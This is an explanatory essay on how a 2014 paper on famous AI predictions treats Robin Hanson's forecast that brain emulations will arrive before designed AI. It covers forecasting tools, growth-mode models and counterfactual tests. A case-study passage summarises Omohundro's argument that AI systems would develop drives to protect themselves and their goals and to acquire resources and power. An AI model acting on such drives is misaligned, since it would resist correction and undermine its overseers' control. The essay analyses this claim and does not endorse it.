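# Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh on Robin Hanson's prediction that brain emulation will come before designed AI

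## What the 2014 paper says about Hanson and brain emulation

A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the behaviour of one particular brain, which engineers would make by scanning that brain and modelling its cells and connections in enough detail. It is also called an "em", an "upload" or a "whole brain emulation". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, acknowledged that the technology might not be feasible even in theory. Designed AI, which includes today's chatbots, is AI that people build by any other method, such as writing its rules by hand or training it on data.

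Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has written about brain emulation since 1994. He predicted that emulations would reach human-level ability before designed AI does.

One place to look for an assessment of that claim is Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, who took well-known forecasts about AI and examined them one at a time. The paper has no case study of Hanson's claim. Its five cases are:

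- the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name
- the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field
- the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980
- the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on "AI drives"

Hanson and emulation come up only in passing.

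Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two centres for research on the risks of advanced AI. They and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh first wrote the paper for a conference's proceedings, and in March 2013 Armstrong posted it in parts on the forum LessWrong, beginning with *AI prediction case study 1* (2013). The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* received the manuscript on 28 March 2013, accepted it four weeks later and put it online on 25 April 2014. The three researchers wanted to provide tools for judging how good a prediction is and how uncertain it ought to be, and hoped that later assessors would also use them, in AI and in other contentious fields.

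Choosing a sample by fame is questionable. A reader commented on Armstrong's post announcing the preprint that experts become famous when they are spectacularly wrong, and outsiders when they turn out to be right, while cautious experts do not become famous. The reply was that this is true, but that overconfidence also appears where selection isn't a problem, such as in conference polls.

### Types, methods and tools

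Armstrong and colleagues count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types. Timelines give dates for milestones. Scenarios are predictions that certain results will follow if certain things happen. Plans are predictions that whoever puts in the effort to carry out a particular plan will reach its goal. "Issues and metastatements" covers problems with particular approaches, arguments that AI is impossible, and general statements about the field.

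They then list six ways of arriving at a prediction:

- A causal model starts from the facts of a situation and works out what those facts will produce.
- A non-causal model extends a past trend without explaining what produces it, and Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, is the authors' example of a successful one.
- The outside view groups a case with similar past cases and extends their pattern to it.
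- Philosophical arguments declare AI impossible or, at their more thoughtful, point out problems that its builders will have to solve.
- Expert judgement bridges the gaps in an argument with a specialist's feel for the field.
- Non-expert judgement bridges them without that training, and the authors put eminent physicists and chief executives here when they talk about AI.

Most real predictions mix several of these. The tools for assessing them come in this order:

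1. Restate the prediction in its most reasonable falsifiable form, without strengthening or weakening it to suit one's own side.
2. Look for hidden assumptions, the unstated premises that the prediction needs in order to follow from the reasons its author gives.
3. Test the model, which for a non-causal model means a counterfactual resiliency check: would it still have held had history gone slightly differently?
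4. Widen the uncertainty, since the prediction has nothing to say about futures in which a hidden assumption turns out false.
5. Bring in empirical evidence, and where the main prediction is untestable for now, tie it to something nearer that people can check.
6. Ask whether the task is one on which experts tend to do well, which depends heavily on whether they get quick feedback.
7. Separate grind from insight, that is, goals that known work and resources will reach from goals that need new ideas.
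8. Give a non-expert no credit for reputation, and imagine the same text coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the search for hidden assumptions "more an art than a science", and say their counterfactual check is new and will need refining. They also conclude that forecasts of when AI will arrive are unreliable, whoever makes them. However, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the finding that experts do no better than non-experts to a spreadsheet error.

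### What a case study looks like

The Omohundro case shows how the tools can be applied to a prediction that, like Hanson's, gives no date. Omohundro argued that AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed into them. One of his examples is a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. That goal leads it to improve itself, protect itself and its goal, and eventually acquire resources and power.

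Armstrong and colleagues first classify the prediction: a metastatement, resting on philosophical argument and expert judgement, with an unspoken use of the outside view, because it puts all goal-maximising agents in one group and expects them to behave alike. Then they split it. The weak claim is that an AI could develop these drives. The strong claim is that it very likely would. Omohundro's argument supports the weak claim well, since each step makes the machine better at its original goal, and they judge that claim "nearly certainly true". The strong claim needs more than he supplied, and they list what it needs:

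- Either superintelligent AIs would differ in motivation from a large share of humanity, or ordinary people raised to superintelligence would develop the drives as well.
- For the AI, the gain from becoming harder to exploit outweighs the risks of turning itself into a strict maximiser of expected utility (a single numerical measure of how good outcomes are).
- Realistic AIs with such a measure are alike enough for one general statement to cover almost all of them.
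- Those AIs would have the drives so strongly that they would sacrifice anything else to their goals.

The first item comes from using humans as a counterexample. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, then the many humans who turn down power and do not try to become more rational are evidence against the strong claim. The second comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, according to which others can exploit any agent whose choices do not amount to maximising expected utility. Omohundro took this as a reason for an AI to rebuild itself to maximise expected utility. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh answer that humans are exploitable in theory but seldom lose much in practice, and that an AI unsure of its own values might think the change too dangerous.

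Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest reading Omohundro as economists read supply and demand curves, as a simplified picture that helps even where real agents depart from it, rather than concluding that he was wrong. They offer no such reading of Hanson's claim that emulations will come first.

### Hanson's article and his growth model

The paper links Hanson's name to two ideas. The first is its example of a scenario: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. The citation is to his 1994 article about uploads in the magazine *Extropy*, "If Uploads Come First". The paraphrase is fair by the paper's definitions, because "AI" there means any machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a human's, and an emulation would be such a machine. But the emulations-first claim is about which of two kinds of machine arrives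 earlier, so it can't be stated using one word for both. The scenario also doesn't assert that its condition will be met, so someone could accept it and still expect designed AI to come first.

The second idea is Hanson's model of economic history, which Armstrong and colleagues use to show how the counterfactual check works. As they summarize it, humanity has passed through a series of radical transformations, and Hanson uses the pattern to predict when the next will come and how fast it will go. They say he expects an AI revolution, and add in a footnote that it may be an emulation revolution instead. They conclude that the model either conflicts with the standard understanding of social and technological development or depends on historical accident far more than it appears to. They add that the check is meant to locate disagreements, not to rule out models.

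An earlier version of the passage, in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), is similarly critical. It refers only to "another technological revolution" and does not mention AI or emulations. Both versions criticize predictions about the timing and pace of the next transformation. Neither discusses whether emulations or designed AI would bring it about.

### Their praise for the emulation roadmap

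Armstrong and colleagues view emulation itself more favourably. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, both of the Future of Humanity Institute, published a technical report that set out the steps to a whole brain emulation. Armstrong and colleagues cite the report three times. They use it as their example of a plan for building AI, in this case by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. They also treat it as one of the few exceptions to the rule that AI prediction has almost no empirical evidence to work with, because the emulation approach yields testable predictions about the near and medium future.

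The third mention matters most for Hanson. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that people can forecast grind fairly well but insight hardly at all. Their example of an insight problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote. If building AI is that sort of problem, dated forecasts need very wide error bars. A forecaster who treats AI as grind therefore has to show that no new insight is necessary, and most who extrapolate from Moore's law merely assume it. Armstrong and his co-authors judge the emulation predictions to be "one of the few that make this case convincingly."

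Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not explain what convinced them. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the roadmap, were Armstrong's colleagues. They thank both men for advice in the acknowledgements. Sandberg sounded less sure in 2014. He regarded scanning as basically an engineering problem that would take about a decade once serious work began. He wrote that turning a scan into a working model was the hardest part to estimate, because it depends partly on luck and nobody can tell in advance what kind of problem it will be. He ran 100,000 simulated futures. Among those that reached emulation, the last piece to arrive was computing hardware in 56 per cent, this neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. He warned that these shares depend heavily on the model. Even so, because the neuroscience depends partly on luck and may come as a sudden breakthrough, it seems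 to require insight more than steady work.

Even if the praise is right, the date of emulation would only be easier to predict, not necessarily early. A project that needs only money and labour could still take a century, and someone could find the missing idea for designed AI next year. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not conclude that emulations will come first, and that conclusion does not follow from their argument.

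### The prediction drawn from Searle

One passage, about Searle's Chinese room argument, does compare a brain-based project with an ordinary one. Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following written instructions without understanding a word. He argued that a computer running a program understands no more than he would. The argument puts no limit on what a computer can do, so it appears to imply no predictions, but Armstrong and colleagues look for some in the intuitions behind it.

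Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh imagine two teams racing to build an AI that can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. One team programs a computer in the standard way, and the other uses brain or brain-like components. If Searle is right, only the second team's machine might truly understand anything. If we also assume that understanding is harder to fake than to have, the second team is more likely to win, everything else being equal. They call this prediction "too early to judge".

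The prediction based on Searle's argument resembles Hanson's claim that emulations will come first, but it concerns a different kind of machine and makes a different comparison. An emulation is a computer program, so by Searle's reasoning it would manipulate symbols as any other program does and would belong with the first team's work. The contrast is plainer in the 2012 version, where Armstrong and Sotala set advanced algorithms against "modified human brains" and predicted only that the second project would more probably produce something that seemed conscious. A machine built from brain-like components without copying anybody's brain would count as designed AI, so success with brain-like hardware would not bring Hanson's prediction closer to coming true. The comparison also assumes "everything else being equal", which excludes the cost of scanning, the size of budgets and the state of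 neuroscience, the factors that would decide which project finishes first.

The prediction is also a deliberately loose reading of Searle. When a commenter on *AI prediction case study 3* (2013) complained that the post stretched the argument beyond its scope, the post's author agreed and said he hoped to get something falsifiable from it.

### The analysis promised in 2012

Armstrong and Sotala first praised the emulation predictions in their 2012 paper, adding that "this will be analyzed in a subsequent paper." They described the 2012 paper as the first in a series. The 2014 paper repeats the praise but omits the promise of further analysis, and the only plan among its case studies is the Dartmouth proposal.

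It is unclear whether the analysis ever appeared. The csauthors.net entry for Kaj Sotala lists four papers from 2014 to 2017, none on emulation predictions, but such an index can easily miss a report or a blog post. It is also unclear whether the journal's text differs from the free preprint in the passages on Hanson and emulation. The two abstracts name the same five cases. There were smaller changes between versions, since the 2013 post lacks the "too early" verdict on the Searle prediction.

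Sandberg's simulation, which he thanks both Armstrong and Hanson for encouraging, is the closest thing to the promised analysis. Sandberg assumed that emulation requires enough computing power, a budget to buy it, a scanner good enough for a whole human brain, and the neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. He gave each a range of possible dates or values, based partly on past computing data and partly on his own guesses. In the model, if emulation ever arrives, it has an even chance of arriving before 2064, and the middle half of the outcomes fall between 2053 and 2080. The model has no corresponding estimate for designed AI, so it cannot show which would come first.

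## Hanson's claim and the assumptions it rests on

The writings of Hanson and his critics provide enough material for the first two steps of the 2014 paper's procedure, restating the prediction in falsifiable form and looking for hidden assumptions. The analysis below applies Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's method, but the text and judgements are not theirs.

### From a supposition to a prediction

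In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) began by supposing that designing intelligence from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people ever take on, and that engineers learn to copy brains before they manage it. In a footnote, he described the difficulty of AI as his impression from nine years of research in the field and added that many AI researchers disagreed. He thought the scenario "rather likely", but noted that the financial precautions he recommended would also suit a world in which AI came before uploads. Hanson's (2012) Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, described the society that would follow but did not discuss feasibility or timing.

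In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) predicted what he had earlier supposed. He expected emulations within the next century or so, and expected other AI to be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. He made the claim most directly in "Researcher Returns Diminish", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he wrote that his estimate of a century was not central, because "even if ems take many centuries, they will still come before" AI reaches human level by the usual methods.

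The post probably dates from mid-2016, because in it Hanson was answering readers who found his book "not weird enough". The book came out on 1 June that year, and a few days earlier the psychiatrist Scott Alexander had ended his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex by wondering whether it was weird enough.

Hanson was more cautious elsewhere. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (July 2016), he described the world "if this is the first kind of cheap human level AI". He told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the scenario might not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one per cent chance deserved a book. In the book, he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions held. Without assuming they held, the figure was 10 per cent in the passage Alexander quoted and 5 per cent in Hanson's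 own later quotation. These figures are minimums, and the key assumptions cover more than the order of arrival, but such a large drop still seems at odds with his claim that emulation "will still come before" designed AI.

### Porting a brain

Hanson compares the brain to an old computer program that somebody wants to run on a new machine. One approach is to watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that behaves the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine respond as the old one would, and then run the old program unchanged. The second approach works even if nobody understands the program. In 1994 Hanson called this "porting" and said that the engineers must understand the language of the original.

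In a brain, that language is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Engineers would have to know how each kind of unit responds to the signals it receives, but not why billions of these units together can write a novel or draft a contract.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution illustrates the idea with a chip from an early Atari video game system. A team called Visual6502 exposed the chip's silicon, photographed it at high resolution and turned the photographs into a digital model of about 20,000 components that runs the old Atari games. But the team had an advantage that anyone scanning a brain will lack, because people designed the chip and its parts form circuits in a few simple ways that show up in a photograph. The shape of a brain cell reveals much less about what the cell does with a signal.

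Emulation therefore needs three technologies, which Hanson has listed in much the same way since at least 2012:

- computers that are cheap, fast and able to do many calculations in parallel
- scans of a whole brain with enough spatial and chemical detail
- a model of every type of brain cell, showing how incoming signals change its internal state and produce outgoing signals

Engineers would fit each scanned cell to the model for its type, connect the models the way the cells were connected in the original brain, and run the result. Hanson told Horgan that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all three probably would be within about a century.

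The other half of the argument is that designed AI will take longer than emulation. In 1994 Hanson expected computers to match the brain's raw power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence into them. By 2016 he had asked AI researchers about progress in their own subfields. Based on their answers, he wrote that at past rates a typical subfield would need two to four centuries to reach human level, and most subfields would need longer. Emulations would therefore come first if they take one century and designed AI takes at least two.

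But that comparison does not support the phrase "many centuries". If emulation took five centuries and designed AI took three, designed AI would come first. Hanson could answer that anything that delayed emulation that long, such as a lasting economic slump, would also delay AI research. That answer fails if the cause of the delay is specific to brains, for example if good models of brain cells prove extremely hard to find.

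### A version that could turn out false

In *Chace on Age of Em*, a reply on his blog to the writer Calum Chace, Hanson said the emulation era starts when emulations are cheaper than humans for most jobs. He expected imperfect emulations to come earlier but to have little use. He gave the example of a person on recreational drugs, who is a very good emulation of the same person sober but is worth much less at work.

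If the same threshold applies to both kinds of machine, the prediction is that *emulations will be able to do most paid jobs more cheaply than humans before designed AI can*. Designed AI may reach the threshold as one system or as many systems together, and both kinds of machine may use robot bodies. The prediction has no deadline, because Hanson did not consider his date central. It could still turn out false long before anyone emulates a brain, if designed AI reaches the threshold first. If neither kind of machine ever reaches it, nobody can determine whether the prediction was right.

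Hanson later offered a bet of his own in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He proposed that soon after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, their work will earn more than some percentage of world income, and his book will be a useful guide to that period. He left the percentage and the time limit unspecified. The bet applies only once cheap emulations exist, so he could win it even if designed AI had reached human level first. He now put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80 per cent. In a large departure from his 2016 claim, he also allowed that computers might be doing most mental work before emulations arrived and took some of it back.

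Hanson's claim, like Omohundro's about AI drives, has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that emulations could come first. It requires only that emulation is possible and that designed AI is hard enough that it might take longer. The 1994 article makes a good case for this version. The strong version is that emulations will come first. When Chace called him dogmatic, Hanson replied that judging one event more likely to happen first is no more dogmatic than judging the opposite. This is a fair defence of "more likely than not", which lies between the two versions, but the phrase "even if ems take many centuries" commits him to the strong version.

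### What the strong version needs

Hanson's reasons lead to the strong version only if several other things are also true:

- Models of individual cells, correctly connected, are enough to reproduce a person's behaviour.
- Research on emulation does not teach engineers enough about the brain to build designed AI sooner.
- Designed AI keeps to its past pace.
- Designed AI has to reach human level in most of its subfields, each at its own pace.
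- Training programs on data is no shortcut.
- Money does not flow mainly to designed AI.

Alexander challenged the reliance on cell models. He wrote that researchers were still unsure how much small molecules matter to brain function, how much glia (brain cells other than neurons) matter, and which processes in the brain are local. Hanson had addressed locality in 1994. He argued that ordinary physics and biochemistry work locally and brains keep functioning through small disturbances, so a good enough model of each small unit should exist, "though it may be hard to find". Glia do not weaken this argument much, since engineers could model them as further types of cell. But the argument shows only that a model exists, and the strong version of his claim depends on when somebody finds it. A rough model may also not be enough, since Hanson himself expected early emulations to go mad if they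 got details such as hormones wrong.

Alexander also argued from history. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane did not flap its wings. This outside-view argument depends on which past cases count as similar. In Alexander's cases a new design was easier than a copy, but Hanson argues that copying is easier for intelligence. Hanson still bears the burden of proof, because he is predicting an exception.

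Bostrom raised the possibility that an attempt to build emulations may instead produce "neuromorphic" AI, meaning designed AI that borrows principles from the brain. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, describes this possibility. Hanson comes closest to replying in "Researcher Returns Diminish", where he considers what engineers could learn from inspecting working emulations. He compares a brain to other programmers' badly organised code, which is very hard to learn programming from, and doubts that inspection would even double the pace of AI research. If he is right, engineers should learn even less from the partial models that come before a complete emulation.

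However, the comparison with messy code assumes that the useful knowledge lies in the brain's overall organisation. Engineers might need only one good idea, such as the rule by which connections strengthen with experience, to build something quite unlike a brain. They would probably find such a rule while making the cell models that emulation requires. In his generally sympathetic Bayesian Investor review, *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey listed a closely related premise among those he found most uncertain: that human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it requires complex systems.

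Alexander expected AI progress to speed up because the future would have a larger economy, better supporting technology and more money for research. But Hanson argues in his book that extra funding usually brings a less than proportionate gain, citing a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked it up and found that it concerned government spending on agricultural research and crop productivity. In the blog post, Hanson argued more broadly that most innovation does not come from formal research, that countries that spend more on research do not grow much faster, and that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress seems to grow more like the square root of their number.

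Even if progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundred times as many researchers would make it ten times faster, and three centuries of work would take thirty years. The past pace already reflects some growth in the number of researchers, so only growth beyond the old trend would shorten the forecast. Hanson had no evidence that such growth would not happen. He said he remembered earlier AI demonstrations that were just as impressive for their time. That is a good reason to distrust excitement, but a weak one for expecting a constant pace over three centuries.

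Alexander's review does not discuss the premise about subfields, although that premise makes Hanson's forecast considerably longer. If half of the subfields reach human level in three centuries, "most" will take longer. Some readers of Overcoming Bias came close to challenging the premise. One argued that companies want machines that are extremely good at driving or bricklaying, and that these specialized machines would beat both emulations and general AI. Another replied that most jobs include many supporting tasks, so a machine that does only the central task does not replace the worker.

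The reply helps Hanson if the machines are specialised, but not if a single method works in many subfields at once, because then the slow subfields would not have to wait for their own discoveries. Hanson considered something like this in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* and called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that quickly produce general AI. In his view, innovation in computer science has been no more sudden than in most other fields. But even a general method developed gradually by many teams would make the typical subfield's past pace a poor guide to when designed AI will reach human level.

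The premise about training is the weakest. In 1994, Hanson contrasted porting a brain that nobody understands with writing intelligent software that somebody would have to understand. Training removes much of that contrast. A programmer writes a learning procedure, which adjusts the program to fit a large body of data, and the result may do things that the programmer could not have written or explained. Designed AI, like a ported brain, could therefore succeed without the deep understanding of intelligence that Hanson expected to take centuries.

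One blog reader made part of this point about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, saying that it used neural-network methods from the 1990s and that the real change was in the hardware. If so, past progress was slow partly because of a shortage of computing power, which would hold back emulations too. Hanson answered in the post that hardware would improve more slowly in the coming decades. He later added that evolution had made the brain's software unusually well integrated, and that artificial software would need unrealistically large investments to match it where brains excel. He cannot answer the objection by saying that trained programs are not "hand-coded", because he defined the usual methods as hand-coded algorithms "including statistics", and narrowing that definition later would change the prediction to save it.

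Hanson expected uploads to be very profitable because they would be valuable workers in a world without human-level AI. But those profits would come only at the end of development. His example of the drugged worker implies that a nearly correct emulation is worth little, and a commenter on his blog added that few people work on emulating worms because an exact copy of a worm has little value. Designed AI can earn money long before it reaches human level by doing one task well, and those earnings can pay for the next improvement. Hanson's point about diminishing returns reduces this advantage but does not reverse it, since extra researchers presumably bring diminishing returns in brain scanning too.

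Hanson did not directly answer Alexander's objections on these matters. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he called the likelihood of his scenario an "auxiliary" topic on which he claimed less expertise, and he spent most of the reply on whether an emulation society would be good.

### The ten-doublings sum

"Researcher Returns Diminish" was mainly a reply to a different objection, that even if emulations come first, they will speed up research so much that designed AI will follow within hours and there will hardly be an age of emulations. Hanson supposed that designed AI needs three more centuries at the past pace of progress. The world economy doubles about every fifteen years, so three centuries contain twenty doublings. If emulations arrive after 150 years, ten doublings remain, and an emulation economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

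Hanson expected emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so for them the ten-month era would last at least a thousand years.

The calculation measures AI progress in economic doublings instead of years. Hanson justified this by saying that growth today comes mainly from innovation, so an economy that grows faster is also innovating faster, in AI as elsewhere. With that premise, the number of doublings left is the number of years between the two arrivals at the old pace, divided by fifteen. Other starting figures change the answer considerably:

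| Years designed AI needs at its past pace | Years until emulations arrive | Doublings left | Length of the era at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 10 | 10 months |
| 300 | 100 | 13.3 | about 13 months |
| 200 | 100 | 6.7 | about 7 months |
| 400 | 100 | 20 | 20 months |
| 50 | 100 | none | no era: designed AI comes first |

The first row is Hanson's example. The second uses his usual estimate of a century for emulation. The last shows that the calculation cannot support the prediction that emulations come first, because it assumes they do and works out how long their lead would last.

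Monthly doubling can also be disputed. Hanson based it on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass and on his model of past growth. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), called it an extraordinary claim for which Hanson lacked the extraordinary evidence. But slower growth would make the era longer, since ten doublings take ten years at one doubling a year. Caplan's objection therefore weakens Hanson's picture of the emulation economy but doesn't support the view that the era would be over in hours.

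Their case depends on AI research speeding up far more than the rest of the economy. Hanson gave a numerical version of it, in which a million emulated researchers are each a hundred times as good as an average one and run a million times faster than a human. If only a thousand average researchers had worked on AI before, progress would become a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

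Diminishing returns alone do not defeat this argument. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that speedup three centuries of work would take about eight hours, roughly what the objectors claimed. Hanson's point about cost is stronger. An emulation that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the imagined team would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it, and an emulation era could happen in the meantime. He added that the same spending could speed up most other kinds of innovation, so AI would not pull far ahead of the economy.

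He allowed for smaller errors in both directions. If the chance to inspect emulated brains doubled the relative pace of AI research, five doublings would remain instead of ten. If half of the growth came from making more emulations rather than from new ideas, twenty would remain.

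## Whether the pattern of past economic growth supports the claim

Hanson took his figure of monthly doubling partly from a model of economic history, the only part of his reasoning that Armstrong and his co-authors tested. Hanson (1998) built the model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting curves to 54 estimates of world product (the total value of everything people produce) going back to two million BC. According to *Modeling the human trajectory*, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, he was the first to study output instead of population over so long a period.

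Nobody recorded economic output for most of that time. The economist Brad De Long estimated it from population. Until recently most people lived near subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced its oldest figures with newer population estimates.

In Hanson's account, output grows at a nearly constant rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one. He calls each of these stretches a growth mode. Before the human ones he places the growth of animal brains, though brain size is not output. His preferred version looks like this:

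| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 550 million BC | 34 million years | about 16 | unknown |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 4856 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250-fold |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | about 140-fold |

The last row looks strange because the model treats the Industrial Revolution as a slow change that was still under way in 2000. Hanson combined the old mode's output *x* and the new mode's output *y* with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). At *a* = 1 the two outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch more sudden, and an *a* near zero draws it out. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it.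 On this fit, the world economy in 2000 was doubling about every 15 years and still speeding up towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

### The date and speed of the next jump

Hanson estimated the speed of the next growth mode by assuming that the next speed-up will resemble a past one. If it matches the switch from hunting to farming, the new doubling time is 6.3 years divided by 246, or 1.3 weeks. If it matches the switch from farming to industry, dividing by 144 gives 2.3 weeks.

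To date the next jump, Hanson assumed that industry will last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode did. If it matched farming or hunting, the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. If it matches brain growth, the jump comes in 2072. Counting the doublings differently gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and a version with four modes since two million BC gave dates from 1963 to 2162. These dates span about two centuries, and several had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000, so the assumption is little help in predicting when the jump will come.

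Hanson's forecast also changed as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson (1998) expected the jump within about 50 years and a doubling time between one month and four years. In one version of the paper's abstract, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within a century.

Hanson tried the model on data up to 1900. The four-mode version forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it put the switch to industry in 2060. He concluded that the model is better at predicting growth rates than timing. But by 1900 industry had been spreading for more than a century, so the exercise shows that the model can extend a change already in progress, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

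The growth rates are also less secure than they look. Ten years later, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson reported that world growth had been fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with little sign of acceleration. That fits badly with an economy whose doubling time is falling from 15 years to 6.3. In the essay he used 15 years and speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold, which give a new doubling time between three weeks and three months. Yet he wrote "from a week to a month", which fits the older 6.3-year figure better. The slip matters only to anyone who relies on the precise speed, since doubling every three months would still be astonishing. Hanson said on his blog that the magazine had made his opening bolder by printing "I expect" where his last draft had "it may follow".

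*A note on historical economic growth* points out that the speed of modern growth could come from continuous acceleration rather than separate modes, and then there would be no past jumps by which to judge the next one. Hanson compared his curves with a hyperbola, a standard curve for continuous acceleration. The hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for his curves, and it reached infinite output in 2004. However, a hyperbola has far fewer numbers to adjust, so it would usually fit worse even if it described the underlying process better. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that hardly anyone in this literature, including Hanson, had dealt systematically with how to measure the quality of a fit.

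### Armstrong's test

In August 2012 Armstrong proposed a way to test models of this kind in a LessWrong post, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*. A model M uses past trends T to make a prediction P, and the real outcome will be O. The model is in trouble if history could plausibly have gone differently in either of these ways:

- T changes, and P with it, but O stays the same.
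- O changes, but T and P stay the same.

Armstrong illustrated this with a made-up theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517. An asteroid landing in the English Channel could have prevented that dominance even if Luther had still published. And if a Luther-like figure had appeared in 1217, but the Church had burnt him and everyone had forgotten him, the theory's input would be different while the West's rise would be unchanged. A defender of the theory would protest that he obviously meant a Europe with printing presses and no asteroids. Armstrong welcomed that protest because the defender would then be stating assumptions that the theory had left out.

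Hanson bases his prediction on the gaps between past revolutions and the growth rates that followed them, but Armstrong found it easy to imagine these being different. A different climate could have kept humans hunting almost indefinitely. Richer crops and hundreds of species fit for domestication, instead of the 30 to 40 that people had, could have brought farming much earlier. The ancient Greeks might have started an industrial revolution, and Charles Babbage might have finished his mechanical computers for the British government. In each case, Hanson's method would have given a different date for emulations.

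These are huge changes, but Armstrong considered them fair because Hanson's model is meant to make the prediction from growth rates alone. If the number of domesticable species also matters, the model omits something important.

Armstrong then considered cases in which economic history was the same but the outcome was different. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and slice, and if decisions were made in one small module, engineers might have had adequate emulations in the 1960s or 1970s. Brains could also have been too delicate to slice at all. Neither difference would have affected how fast farmers or factories multiplied, so the model would still predict the same date.

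In the post, he concluded that Hanson's model fails. The papers that followed were milder. Armstrong and Sotala thought that anyone who accepts the model has to believe that Protestantism was either inevitable or unnecessary for industry. They warned against arguing that Hanson must be wrong because Protestantism was both a fluke and essential. Their conclusion is more useful than a verdict that the model passes or fails, because historians can investigate whether Protestantism was inevitable or unnecessary.

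Armstrong and colleagues were harsher with Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns covers the evolution of life as well as technology. After considering similar counterfactuals, they called the law "almost certainly in error", arguing that it conflicts with accepted theories in fields in which he is not an expert.

### Moore's law and the readers' objections

Armstrong tried the same test on Moore's law but found nothing that would clearly have stopped the trend. He imagined that some transistor designs were unavailable, that Intel went bust early, and that nobody discovered photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. The 2014 paper adds that Moore's law may need a free market, which would be a hidden assumption that the test revealed.

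But this success may come partly from ignorance. A model could pass the test because nobody knows enough about the causes behind it to imagine how they might have failed. Armstrong and colleagues say Moore's law is so hard to break partly because there is no agreement about why it works.

A reader of the 2012 post accused Armstrong of going easy on Moore's law, since a worldwide conversion to Amish principles would have ended it. Armstrong replied that he had used only the kinds of upheaval that each model is supposed to have held through already. The period Hanson's model covers includes pandemics and near-extinctions, while the period of Moore's law includes economic crises, which do not seem to have slowed it. This rule is sensible, but the critic must still decide which upheavals are of the same kind.

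Another reader argued that the Greek example barely affects Hanson's forecast, because moving industry back two thousand years would shorten the farming era from roughly 12,000 years to 10,000 and might shift the estimate by a decade. Hanson's figures roughly support this. Two thousand years is 2.2 doublings at the farming rate, and removing 2.2 doublings from the industrial era shortens it by 14 years if the doubling time is 6.3 years, or by 33 years if it is 15.

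A bigger problem with the example is that the test requires the outcome to stay the same while the inputs change. But if the Greeks had industrialised, computers and brain research would probably have come much earlier as well, so the prediction and the outcome would have moved together and the model would have passed the test. The examples about brain anatomy avoid this problem, which makes them the stronger half of Armstrong's case.

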